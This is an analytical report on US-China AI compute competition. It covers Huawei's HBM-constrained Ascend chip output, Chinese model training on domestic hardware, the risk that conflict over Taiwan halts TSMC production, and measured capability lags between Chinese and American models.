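CXMT's technology is improving too. It has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation before the newest, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Yet Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping its own HBM without saying who made it. 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), a summary of brokers' research, describes an unusual design in which Huawei bonds whole wafers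 of memory together and gives the stack a connection twice as wide as the HBM4 standard. Epoch AI's model assumes that wafers from CXMT and XMC become conventional stacks, so its estimate of how much memory Huawei gets from each wafer may be wrong.

### What China could make with its own memory

If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make only 240,000 chips in 2026, or about 120,000 H100 equivalents. Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times as large. Epoch AI splits that ratio into two factors, how much usable HBM each company has and how much compute it gets from each gigabyte.

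| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute (the product of the two rows above) | About 200 times | About 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The advantage in usable HBM shrinks because CXMT starts more wafers and wastes fewer of them, but the advantage in compute per gigabyte grows because Nvidia's processors get faster without needing much more memory. Epoch AI assumes that in 2028 Nvidia will mostly sell the Rubin Ultra, with about 9.6 H100e of compute and 256 GB of memory. Huawei's Ascend 960DT has about 1 H100e and 288 GB.

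Huawei's total output in 2028 would be just under one million H100e, hardly more than in 2026. Chinese HBM would have replaced the foreign stockpile without raising output much. Nvidia's output would have quadrupled to nearly 100 million H100e, so Huawei's would fall from almost 4% of Nvidia's to about 1%. Huawei would have far more memory by then, but SMIC's older process would limit how much computing it could do with that memory.

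Smuggling could raise these figures but not close the gap. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese makers, it would spend more than $40 billion and still produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

Huawei's output compares better with Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. By this measure, Huawei's output would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

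### Faster chips and larger systems

Huawei announced a faster schedule soon after Epoch AI finished its model. According to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), the company now expects the 960DT to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of its previous schedule, and plans a new generation every year after that.

| Chip | Planned date | H100e | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | In volume by early 2027 | 0.5 | 4 TB/s |
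| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 1 | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | About 2 | 14.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | About 4 | Not announced |

Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's best chip in 2027, the Rubin, to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's best, the 950. The ratio would fall to about nine if Huawei ships the 960DT on time. But while memory is scarce, an early 960DT would do little to increase the total compute Huawei can produce. The 960DT is twice as fast as the 950DT but uses three times as much memory as the 96 GB version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026. Huawei would therefore get a third less compute from the same supply of HBM by making 960DTs instead of that version.

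Huawei also compensates for slow chips by connecting many of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascends across 16 racks, while Nvidia's fastest network links 72 processors in one rack. Huawei has deployed more than a thousand of these systems. Eric Xu, one of its chairmen, attributes the systems' size to faster connections between racks, according to *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (母, 2026). Xu says each chip in Huawei's newest systems can exchange up to 800 gigabytes per second with other racks, compared with 200 for Nvidia's.

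The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects 8,192 chips. Together they provide about 4,100 H100e, the same as 17 Nvidia racks with 72 B300 processors each. But unlike the chips in a CloudMatrix 384 or an Nvidia rack, those in a SuperPoD cannot all communicate at full speed at once. Huawei's figure of 1 TB/s per chip is the rate at which each chip can send data into the network. Data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links that may be congested.

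This matters less for some models. Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's many parts. An operator can spread those parts over thousands of Ascends, so that each chip has less to store and compute. The chips exchange many messages, but most are tiny, so the bandwidth between them is not the main limit.

Huawei also claims that its networking raises the useful work done by a 100,000-chip cluster from 20% to 35% of its theoretical maximum (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场*). If customers see the same improvement, it would have the same effect as adding 75% more chips. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems, but notes that Huawei has not published the network measurements outsiders would need to judge them.

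### Cheaper memory for part of the work

Half of the Ascends in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate contain no HBM. Huawei can sell them because a model answers a question in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer piece by piece and repeatedly fetches its parameters from memory. A 950PR with slow memory is adequate for prefill, and operators can leave decode to chips with HBM.

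Patel and colleagues had said slower memory was unsuitable for leading language models or for serving them at scale. Dividing the work between two kinds of chip answers part of that objection, though it does little for training. It also suggests that Epoch AI's estimate for 2028 is too low, because the estimate counts only chips with HBM. If Huawei kept making 750,000 of the cheaper chips a year and doubled their speed, they would add about 750,000 H100e, but Huawei's output would still be under 2% of Nvidia's.

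### Training large models on Chinese chips

Chinese developers have long preferred to train on American hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that, of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, over 90% were trained on Western chips. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware, from iFlytek, did not appear until January 2024.

Huawei's unstable software, CANN, was a large part of the problem, and Huawei had to send engineers to help customers move their code to it. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers present, and it went back to Nvidia.

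By 2026, the record had improved. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese processors. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, worked out what this involved. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, a short piece of text. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and Meituan used 35 trillion tokens:

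6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80 GB H800. This rules out the 910C and the 950, so Cunningham concludes that they were probably 910Bs or similar chips. At 30% of their theoretical speed, and with an allowance for breakdowns, 50,000 of them would have needed about 33 days to train LongCat-2.0. Meituan says errors never forced it to return to an earlier saved version of the model. It did not publish how long the run took or how efficiently the chips worked, so LongCat-2.0 shows that training on this scale is possible but not how much chip time it takes. The model performs about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

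DeepSeek's newer V4 is a less certain example. Reuters reported that it was partly trained on Ascends, but neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has said which part of the training used them. According to a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's newest. Cunningham thinks these chips could handle most of DeepSeek's work for users and much of its post-training, the refinement that follows the main training run. The evidence does not show that they were used for the main run.

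Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three Huawei 950DTs when running models, and of eight to ten when training a leading model. By that estimate, Liang's ratio of four to one is reasonable for running models. The ratio of raw speed in Epoch AI's comparison is about seven, so H100e understates Huawei's chips for running models and overstates them for training a leading model.

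Cunningham also estimated what it would take to train a model like Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model from 2026. A cluster of 50,000 950DTs could complete the main training run in about 49 days, compared with five days for the same number of GB300s. The main run may be a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a model, because researchers first have to test many designs. A laboratory would therefore need 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would be enough for three to six such projects, if Huawei sold them for no other purpose.

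Huawei's chief chip scientist, Liao Heng, expects China to have six or seven leading laboratories within two years, all training models much larger than today's. Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026) quotes Xu as saying Chinese developers' use of the 950DT will depend more on how many Huawei can supply than on persuasion.

Huawei's software may improve as more laboratories depend on it. Huawei says more than 40 models have been trained natively on its Ascend chips, and outsiders now make up 61% of CANN's developers. But DeepSeek and Moonshot, which made Kimi K3, still seem to save their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

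### Other Chinese designers

Huawei has several domestic competitors. Cambricon, whose chips are popular with ByteDance, shipped an estimated 142,000 in 2025. Iluvatar CoreX had delivered about 52,000 by mid-2025, and Biren has reported more than 10,000 in use. Baidu and Alibaba also design their own AI chips.

These companies add less to China's total than one might expect, because they compete with Huawei for the same memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. If the other designers got as much compute from each gigabyte as Huawei does, all Chinese designers together would produce about 1.5 million H100e from domestic HBM in 2028. Counting every designer would raise the American total even more, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia to use only 44% of the world's HBM that year.

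A laboratory also can't easily combine chips from several Chinese companies to train one model, because the chips use different software, networks and number formats. Other companies' chips are more useful for separate jobs, such as experiments and running finished models, which would free Huawei's largest clusters for training.

Xu said in September 2026 that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market, but he gave no figures and admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. Nvidia's share fell from about 90% before the export controls to 50% by May 2025, according to its chief executive at the time. Xu's claim is plausible because Nvidia has been able to deliver so few chips to China. Ascend's lead would reflect Nvidia's absence more than Huawei's capacity, since Xu also said that Huawei could not meet Chinese demand and had no plans for a full expansion abroad.

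### How wrong could the model be?

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 may be slightly too high. It includes 320,000 950DTs, but Xu said in September that large-scale supply would start only at the end of the year or early in 2027. The first cluster of 950DTs opened in November at a cost of $150 million, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 per chip, $150 million would buy at most 7,500. If all the 950DTs were delayed until 2027, Huawei's output for 2026 would be about 720,000 H100e.

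Huawei says it is also installing and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips. If these are 950DTs, the cluster alone would use four fifths of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate for the year. The 256,000 figure could be a planned size that Huawei will reach later, or Huawei could have more memory than Epoch AI thinks.

The 25-fold gap also depends on which speeds Epoch AI used for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's 950 on 4-bit numbers, but only about 4.5 times as fast on the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek uses for training. If Epoch AI used the 4-bit speeds, switching to the 8-bit speeds could reduce the gap, though not below about 15-fold.

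For 2028, much depends on Nvidia's designs. Early reports put the Rubin Ultra's memory at 1,000 GB, but more recent ones suggest as little as 192 GB. If the chip had four times the memory Epoch AI assumed but no extra speed, Nvidia's ninefold advantage in compute per gigabyte would fall to a little over twofold, and the same supply of HBM would be enough for far fewer chips. Huawei's chips could also be better than Epoch AI assumed. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the coming 960PR will be twice as fast on 4-bit numbers as expected.

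None of these changes would bring Huawei near Nvidia by 2028. The forecast for 2030 is much less certain, because CXMT and its competitors are building so many factories. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese companies start two million DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. If Huawei put that memory into 980s, it would produce 12 to 18 million H100e that year.

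That is only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. If Nvidia's output kept doubling every year after that, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 3% to 5% of Nvidia's, about the same percentage as in 2026. But Huawei would be making more than half as much compute in one year as the whole world had at the end of 2025.

### Stacking logic

Huawei plans to stack one layer of logic on top of another after 2030, using a technique it calls LogicFolding. The technique joins copper pads on the two dies directly, which allows many more connections than the solder bumps in most HBM stacks. Stacking fits more transistors in the same footprint and lets some signals travel a short distance vertically instead of crossing the die.

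Huawei is starting with phone processors. It reports that its partly folded Kirin chip of 2026 has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint, uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher clock speed. The chip does not achieve the power and speed gains at the same time, because Huawei measured the power saving with the chip running more slowly.

Folding an AI chip will be much harder. A phone processor gives off perhaps 10 watts of heat, while an Ascend gives off hundreds. Yield is also a bigger problem. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks will work (0.7^2 = 49%). At the same defect rate, only 12% of the largest AI dies would work, and just over 1% of their stacks. Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing dies before stacking them, but it would then have to align and bond each one separately.

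The first folded Ascend, the 990, is due in 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic in 2028, in its Feynman generation, using TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Two layers made with that process would hold over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, compared with 137 million for Huawei's unfolded 2028 Ascends. Huawei hopes to reach 400 million in its phone chips by 2031.

China is better prepared for stacking than for lithography. Its packaging companies have decades of experience, and the memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers in this way to make storage chips. Export controls cover some of the tools that make the vertical connections but few of the bonding machines. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market in one type of bonding machine, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Chinese factories may therefore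 have much of the equipment they need before any government restricts it, just as CXMT bought years' worth of memory tools in 2024.

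## What does dependence on Taiwan do to the strategy?

Nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips come from Taiwan, which Beijing claims as Chinese territory and which lies about 130 km off the Chinese coast at the nearest point. China could halt production at TSMC's factories there within days, even though it may need ten years or more to copy them. Any American plan to stay ahead by controlling chips therefore depends on peace in the Taiwan Strait, or on moving production somewhere safer before a conflict starts.

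### How much still comes from Taiwan

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking range from 62% to more than 90%. Bloomberg Economics calculates that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips (processors, not memory). That figure uses 2024 data and covers phone and laptop processors, many of which Samsung and Intel make elsewhere. The Observer Research Foundation's *The global microchip conflict* gives Taiwan more than 90% of leading-edge production, probably because it counts only newer chips.

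The higher figure is closer to the truth for AI chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) write in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that Taiwan makes virtually all the advanced chips behind the leading models. The consultancy Chmura reports that, as of January 2026, 94% of American imports of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, came from Taiwan.

American companies also depend on Taiwan for much of what surrounds the chip. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 partners there, and AMD's competing system relies on Taiwanese packaging companies and server makers.

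TSMC does its advanced packaging at six sites in Taiwan. According to 赵's *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美*, the company plans to increase its CoWoS packaging capacity by more than 80% a year between 2022 and 2027, which would multiply it about nineteenfold. In June 2026, TSMC started building a third packaging plant in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan.

### What Arizona makes

TSMC's first factory in Phoenix, Arizona, has made 4 nm-class chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. The factory makes dies for Nvidia's AI chips, but GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the factory is also making more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026.

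| Arizona plant | Process | Progress by December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First factory | 4 nm class | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second factory | 3 nm class | Building finished in 2025; machines due from late 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third factory | 2 nm and 1.6 nm class | Machines due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth factory | Not specified | Early construction | Reportedly by 2030 |
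| Fifth factory | Not specified | Ground broken on 4 December | No date announced |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | Reportedly by 2028 |

Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) gives the dates for moving in machines, and Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) gives the reported dates for the fourth factory and for packaging. TSMC has sometimes moved faster than planned. For example, it moved the second factory's start forward from 2028 because American customers asked for chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

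TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona. In July 2026, it added four plants to its plans, bringing the total to 12 chip factories and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). President Trump has said he expects the United States to have half the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. But the Taiwanese government called even a 40% shift "impossible", according to a Reuters report cited in the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

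The published dates support the Taiwanese view. Nvidia's Rubin chips need a 3 nm process, which Arizona will not have before the second half of 2027. TSMC is still adding 3 nm capacity in Taiwan, where another factory is due to open in the first half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026).

The United States has a bigger gap in packaging than in fabrication. Many AI dies made in Arizona have to cross the Pacific to become finished chips until TSMC or its partner Amkor opens an advanced packaging plant in the state. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought in 2025 that the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

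### If the factories stopped

Bloomberg Economics expects that a Chinese invasion would begin with missile strikes. Some might hit chip factories by accident, because many military targets are close to industrial areas. Undamaged factories would probably stop production too, since cyberattacks could cut off their power, engineers might stay home, and a naval blockade would stop shipments of materials and finished chips. A blockade alone could have much the same effect, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and many of the materials its factories use.

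Bloomberg Economics suggests that China might also try something milder and announce a new customs authority to inspect everything entering or leaving Taiwan. If Taiwan and the United States let this happen, Beijing could allow phone chips through but hold back Nvidia's, the same chips that Washington denies to China. It could then offer to release them in return for looser export controls. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical settlement that gives China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology. The essay is mostly speculation, by its author's own account, but Washington did suspend one export control in 2025 to restore its supply of Chinese minerals.

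If all supply from Taiwan stopped, existing data centres in the United States and China would keep running. At the growth rates described earlier, the world will have about 50 million H100e at the end of 2026. If 72% of them are in the United States, it would have 36 million when a war began. China would have about 3.7 million on its own soil: two million from a year earlier, 1.1 million that Huawei and other Chinese designers added in 2026, and perhaps 0.6 million smuggled or bought under licence. Chinese companies would lose the million or so that they rent abroad. The United States would therefore start the war with about ten times as much computing power as China.

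New American supply would depend on Arizona, Intel and Samsung. Suppose the first Arizona factory made dies for Nvidia's B300, which uses two large dies and counts as 2.3 H100e. A wafer has room for about 60 such dies. If two thirds of them were usable, each wafer would yield:

60 × 2/3 ÷ 2 × 2.3 ≈ 46 H100e

TSMC's Arizona site could match Huawei's entire output for 2026, about 880,000 H100 equivalents, with only 1,600 wafers a month. TSMC expects the whole site to produce tens of thousands of wafers a month.

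Turning those dies into finished chips would be harder. Intel and Amkor would have to take over the packaging that TSMC does in Taiwan, and designers might have to adapt their chips to the new packaging. High-bandwidth memory comes mainly from South Korea, close to the fighting, and Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan. American output could therefore be very low for the first year or two.

The table below shows how the balance might look five years after the start of a war. It assumes that China makes 1.5 million H100e a year, roughly what all Chinese designers together could produce with Chinese-made memory in 2028.

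| Case | United States | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day of the war | 36 million | 3.7 million | 10 to 1 |
| After five years, if America makes no chips | 36 million | 11 million | 3 to 1 |
| The same, if a tenth of all chips also fail each year | 21 million | 8 million | 2.5 to 1 |
| After five years, if America makes 5 million H100e a year | 61 million | 11 million | 5 to 1 |

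The last case would take about 9,000 wafers a month. Memory is the most important uncertainty on the Chinese side. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, and China might then catch up with America around the end of 2031 if America had made nothing since 2026. But that case assumes peace. In a war, Chinese factories would probably lose access to Japanese photoresist and ASML's engineers, and American forces might bomb the factories.

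So the United States would probably stay ahead in compute for at least five years, but its lead would shrink unless it could restart production. Losing that production would undo an important part of the case for export controls. Harithas argues that China's improvised supplies will fall short as leading models need more compute, but if American companies could not buy more chips either, they could not keep raising the amount that China had to match. TSMC's chief executive has said that AI companies are short of chips rather than power, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, so they are unlikely to have large reserves of chips.

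Nobody knows how long recovery would take. The LessWrong essay cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction that world processor output would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

A strategy for lasting dominance is exposed to the risk of a war or blockade over Taiwan every year. Bloomberg Economics considers the probability of war low for now but rising. At an arbitrary 3% a year, the chance of at least one war or full blockade would be 26% over ten years (1 − 0.97^10) and 60% over thirty.

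### Who would be hurt more?

RAND, an American research organisation, explored the politics of a crisis in a tabletop exercise, in which participants play out a scenario and decide how to respond. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise, whose participants came from Congress, the executive branch and industries that rely on chips. In one scenario Taiwan accepted unification with China peacefully, and in another it resisted.

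The United States never gained an advantage in either. Martin and colleagues concluded that supporting Taiwanese resistance could lead to long economic turbulence that American politicians could not sustain, and that there were no good short-term ways to replace the lost chips. Most players had not known how long alternative factories would take to build or how much they would cost.

This kind of exercise is better evidence of how officials might react than of how large the losses would be. These players also knew little about the industry, and TSMC had not yet opened its first Arizona factory. But in the peaceful scenario, Beijing would gain authority over TSMC's Taiwanese factories without damaging them, a danger that the economic models leave out. Washington could still withhold American machines and parts, but doing so would shut down its own main supplier.

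Bloomberg Economics modelled five scenarios, from reconciliation to a war between the United States and China, and estimated the damage from lost chips, lost trade and falling markets. It assumed that industries would cut production in line with the chip shortage, because a carmaker cannot finish a car without an essential chip. In the war scenario, production of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75%. China's factories, which would keep their ordinary chips at home, face a 30% shortfall. The model also includes damage to suppliers in other industries, such as metals, and assumes that all trade between the United States and China stops.

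Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output. China's economy would shrink by 11%, America's by 6.6% and South Korea's by 23%. Bloomberg warns that the American loss could be larger, because the model leaves out a Chinese ban on mineral exports and may understate a crash in AI shares. Stockpiles of chips could reduce the losses, and so could a shorter war. The estimate assumes a full year of fighting, but the analysts think a few months is plausible.

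Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. It used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Tracing chips through these tables shows how much of an economy depends on them, including companies that never buy a chip directly. Epoch AI analyzed both a loss of Taiwanese supply and a wider break in trade.

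China loses more than the United States in both models, though Bloomberg Economics' figures imply a ratio of Chinese to American losses of only 1.7. The two ratios are not directly comparable because the models include different kinds of damage. China is probably more exposed because it makes so many of the world's electronic goods.

A war over Taiwan would put more of America's AI industry at risk than of China's. Export controls have already forced Huawei to replace TSMC with SMIC, so China would lose little of its own AI chip production if Taiwan's factories stopped, while American companies would lose most of theirs. China would still risk more of its overall economy than the United States would.

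### Do the factories deter an attack?

Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that it would be pointless for China to seize Taiwan's chip factories, because the factories need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software. If TSMC could make chips using only Taiwanese inputs, they argue, China could profit by seizing the factories and running them. In their view, the factories alone would therefore endanger Taiwan, whereas many people believe they act as a "silicon shield" because China and the United States would both lose too much if fighting stopped production. They contrast chips with oil, which Japan went to war for in the 1940s, because an army that captures an oil field can pump the oil itself.

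But China might also attack to deprive the United States of chips, and destroying the factories would do that as well as capturing them. A 2021 paper in the US Army War College's quarterly proposed that the United States destroy TSMC's factories to make an invasion too damaging for Beijing, according to Fortune (2023). That threat might deter a government that wanted to use the factories, but it would not deter one whose aim was to destroy them.

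Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think American export controls could give Beijing such a motive. The controls deny China the best chips from Taiwan, so China has less to lose if production there stops. If Chinese leaders also came to believe that AI was about to give the United States an insurmountable advantage, they might attack before that happened. Pham and Scholten discuss a more general version of this argument by the political scientist Dale Copeland. In his theory, trade discourages war only while leaders expect the trade to continue, and a country that depends on trade it expects to lose may decide to fight.

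However, the controls have left most of China's reasons for restraint in place. They cover AI chips and other advanced products for particular buyers, but Taiwan also has 31% of the world's capacity to make less advanced logic chips. Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo rely on processors that TSMC makes for Qualcomm and MediaTek. This wider trade helps explain why China's losses are so large in both economic models. But China could have less reason for restraint if it replaces more of these chips with its own. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign foundries, including TSMC, to make their advanced chips.

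The Council on Foreign Relations takes that proposal as evidence that Beijing does not want Taiwan for its factories. China claimed the island long before AI chips mattered, and Xi Jinping has tied his legacy to unification. This is a good reason to doubt that chips would be the main cause of a war, but a weaker reply to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who agree that politics comes first and fear that AI could affect when a war starts.

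They also give several reasons why Xi might wait. China's economy is fragile, its armed forces have little combat experience and have had recent corruption scandals, and its leaders may not think that artificial general intelligence is close.

A strike would also leave American data centres running, and they have about ten times as much compute as China's. The strike would help China only if the United States still needed many more chips to turn its lead into a decisive advantage. AI researchers disagree about whether it would need them, and Chinese leaders would have to be very sure of the answer to risk a war with the United States.

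The danger of an attack on Taiwan depends on what Beijing thinks the controls are for. If China's leaders expect to be a few years behind in AI, they can wait and try to catch up. Waiting would look much worse if they believed that the United States was close to permanent dominance. American officials who promise such dominance therefore make an attack more tempting, whether or not they can achieve it.

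### What changes if the factories move

Moving production to Arizona would make the chokepoint more secure. American courts and inspectors would have direct authority over the factories, and a blockade of Taiwan would not stop production there. China would also have less incentive to attack Taiwan to cut off America's chip supply. The drawback, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point out, is that Beijing can anticipate the move. If an attack would do less damage to American AI after 2030 than before, China has a reason to act early.

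Some dependence would remain even then. TSMC develops its new processes mainly in Taiwan, so the Arizona factories could fall behind if the island were lost, unless the research centre planned for Arizona could take over. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China (Ruberry, *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) considers self-sufficiency unrealistic for the American chip industry and recommends stockpiling minerals and approving second suppliers instead.

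Moving chip production out of Taiwan could leave the island less protected. The United States has had no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan since 1980, and Trump suggested during his 2024 campaign that Taiwan should pay for its defence. If American companies no longer needed Taiwanese factories, a president would have one less reason to risk a war with China. The Stimson Center reports that American pressure to move production has already reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States and raised doubts about the "silicon shield", the idea that Taiwan's chip industry helps protect it from attack.

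But the United States also has reasons to support Taiwan that would remain if the chip factories moved. In 1996, when TSMC was a much smaller company, the United States sent an aircraft carrier through the strait during a confrontation between China and Taiwan. Taiwan is part of a chain of islands, from Japan to the Philippines, that limits the reach of China's navy. Other allies would also see a failure to defend Taiwan as a sign that the United States might not defend them.

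TSMC's plans also leave Taiwan with much of its importance. The company's next major process, A14, is due to enter volume production in 2028, but TSMC has given no date for making it in Arizona. American chip designers who want the newest process will probably have to keep buying from Taiwan, which preserves some of the island's protection and leaves the United States exposed to a blockade of Taiwan.

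## Does a lead in compute produce a lasting lead in AI capability?

At the end of 2025, the United States had about five times as much AI compute as Chinese companies could use, even counting their smuggled and rented chips. Yet on most tests, the best Chinese models were less than a year behind the best American ones. Control of the chip supply can lead to lasting dominance only if the compute gap produces a capability lag that is long enough to matter and does not shrink.

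### What extra compute buys

AI laboratories use compute to train models, to run experiments and to put finished models to work.

With more training compute, a developer can give a model more parameters, more text to learn from, or more practice on problems whose answers a computer can check, but the returns diminish. Each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the model's error in predicting text by a roughly constant fraction, so going from 10 units of compute to 100 helps about as much as going from 1 to 10.

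Laboratories need experiments because researchers can rarely tell in advance which design or data mixture will work. A laboratory with seven times as many chips can test more ideas, or test them at a larger scale, where the results better predict how the final model will perform. It probably won't find seven times as many good ideas, since researchers try the most promising ones first.

Returns to extra compute diminish much less when running finished models than when training new ones. Each running copy needs its own share of chips, so a country with seven times its rival's compute can run seven times as many copies of the same model. It could get far more work out of AI even if the two countries' best models were equally good.

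### How far behind are Chinese models?

In November 2026, American senators cited a lag of six to nine months between Chinese and American models, and Ahmed (2026) put it at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Several published measurements fall in or near that range. To measure the lag, analysts give many models the same tests, combine each model's results into one score, and work out how long ago an American model first reached the score of the best Chinese one.

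Every model at the top of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CAISI (2026) adapted a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ, and assumes:

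probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. On its scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)). If GPT-5.5 solved a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 would solve it about 7% of the time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

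DeepSeek's own results made V4 look about as good as American models two months old. They differ from CAISI's results mainly because of the choice of tests. On published mathematics contests, V4 scored within three points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a semi-private test of abstract reasoning, the scores were 46% and 79%. Developers can train on material that resembles public tests, deliberately or not, so the private tests are better evidence. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but it chose its tests before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on one public benchmark, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain V4's lower scores.

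Epoch AI found a shorter lag, averaging four months since January 2026, when it compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run the models, and Chinese companies make most of the leading ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

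Along with the four-month lag, Epoch AI reported an average gap of 8 points on its index. It also reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. The four-month and seven-month figures can differ because American scores rise in jumps, so a Chinese model may match a recent American release shortly before the next one leaves it well behind.

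| Measurement | Chinese models tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from 2023 | The best at each time | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | The best open-weight models, mostly Chinese | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models | 4 months |

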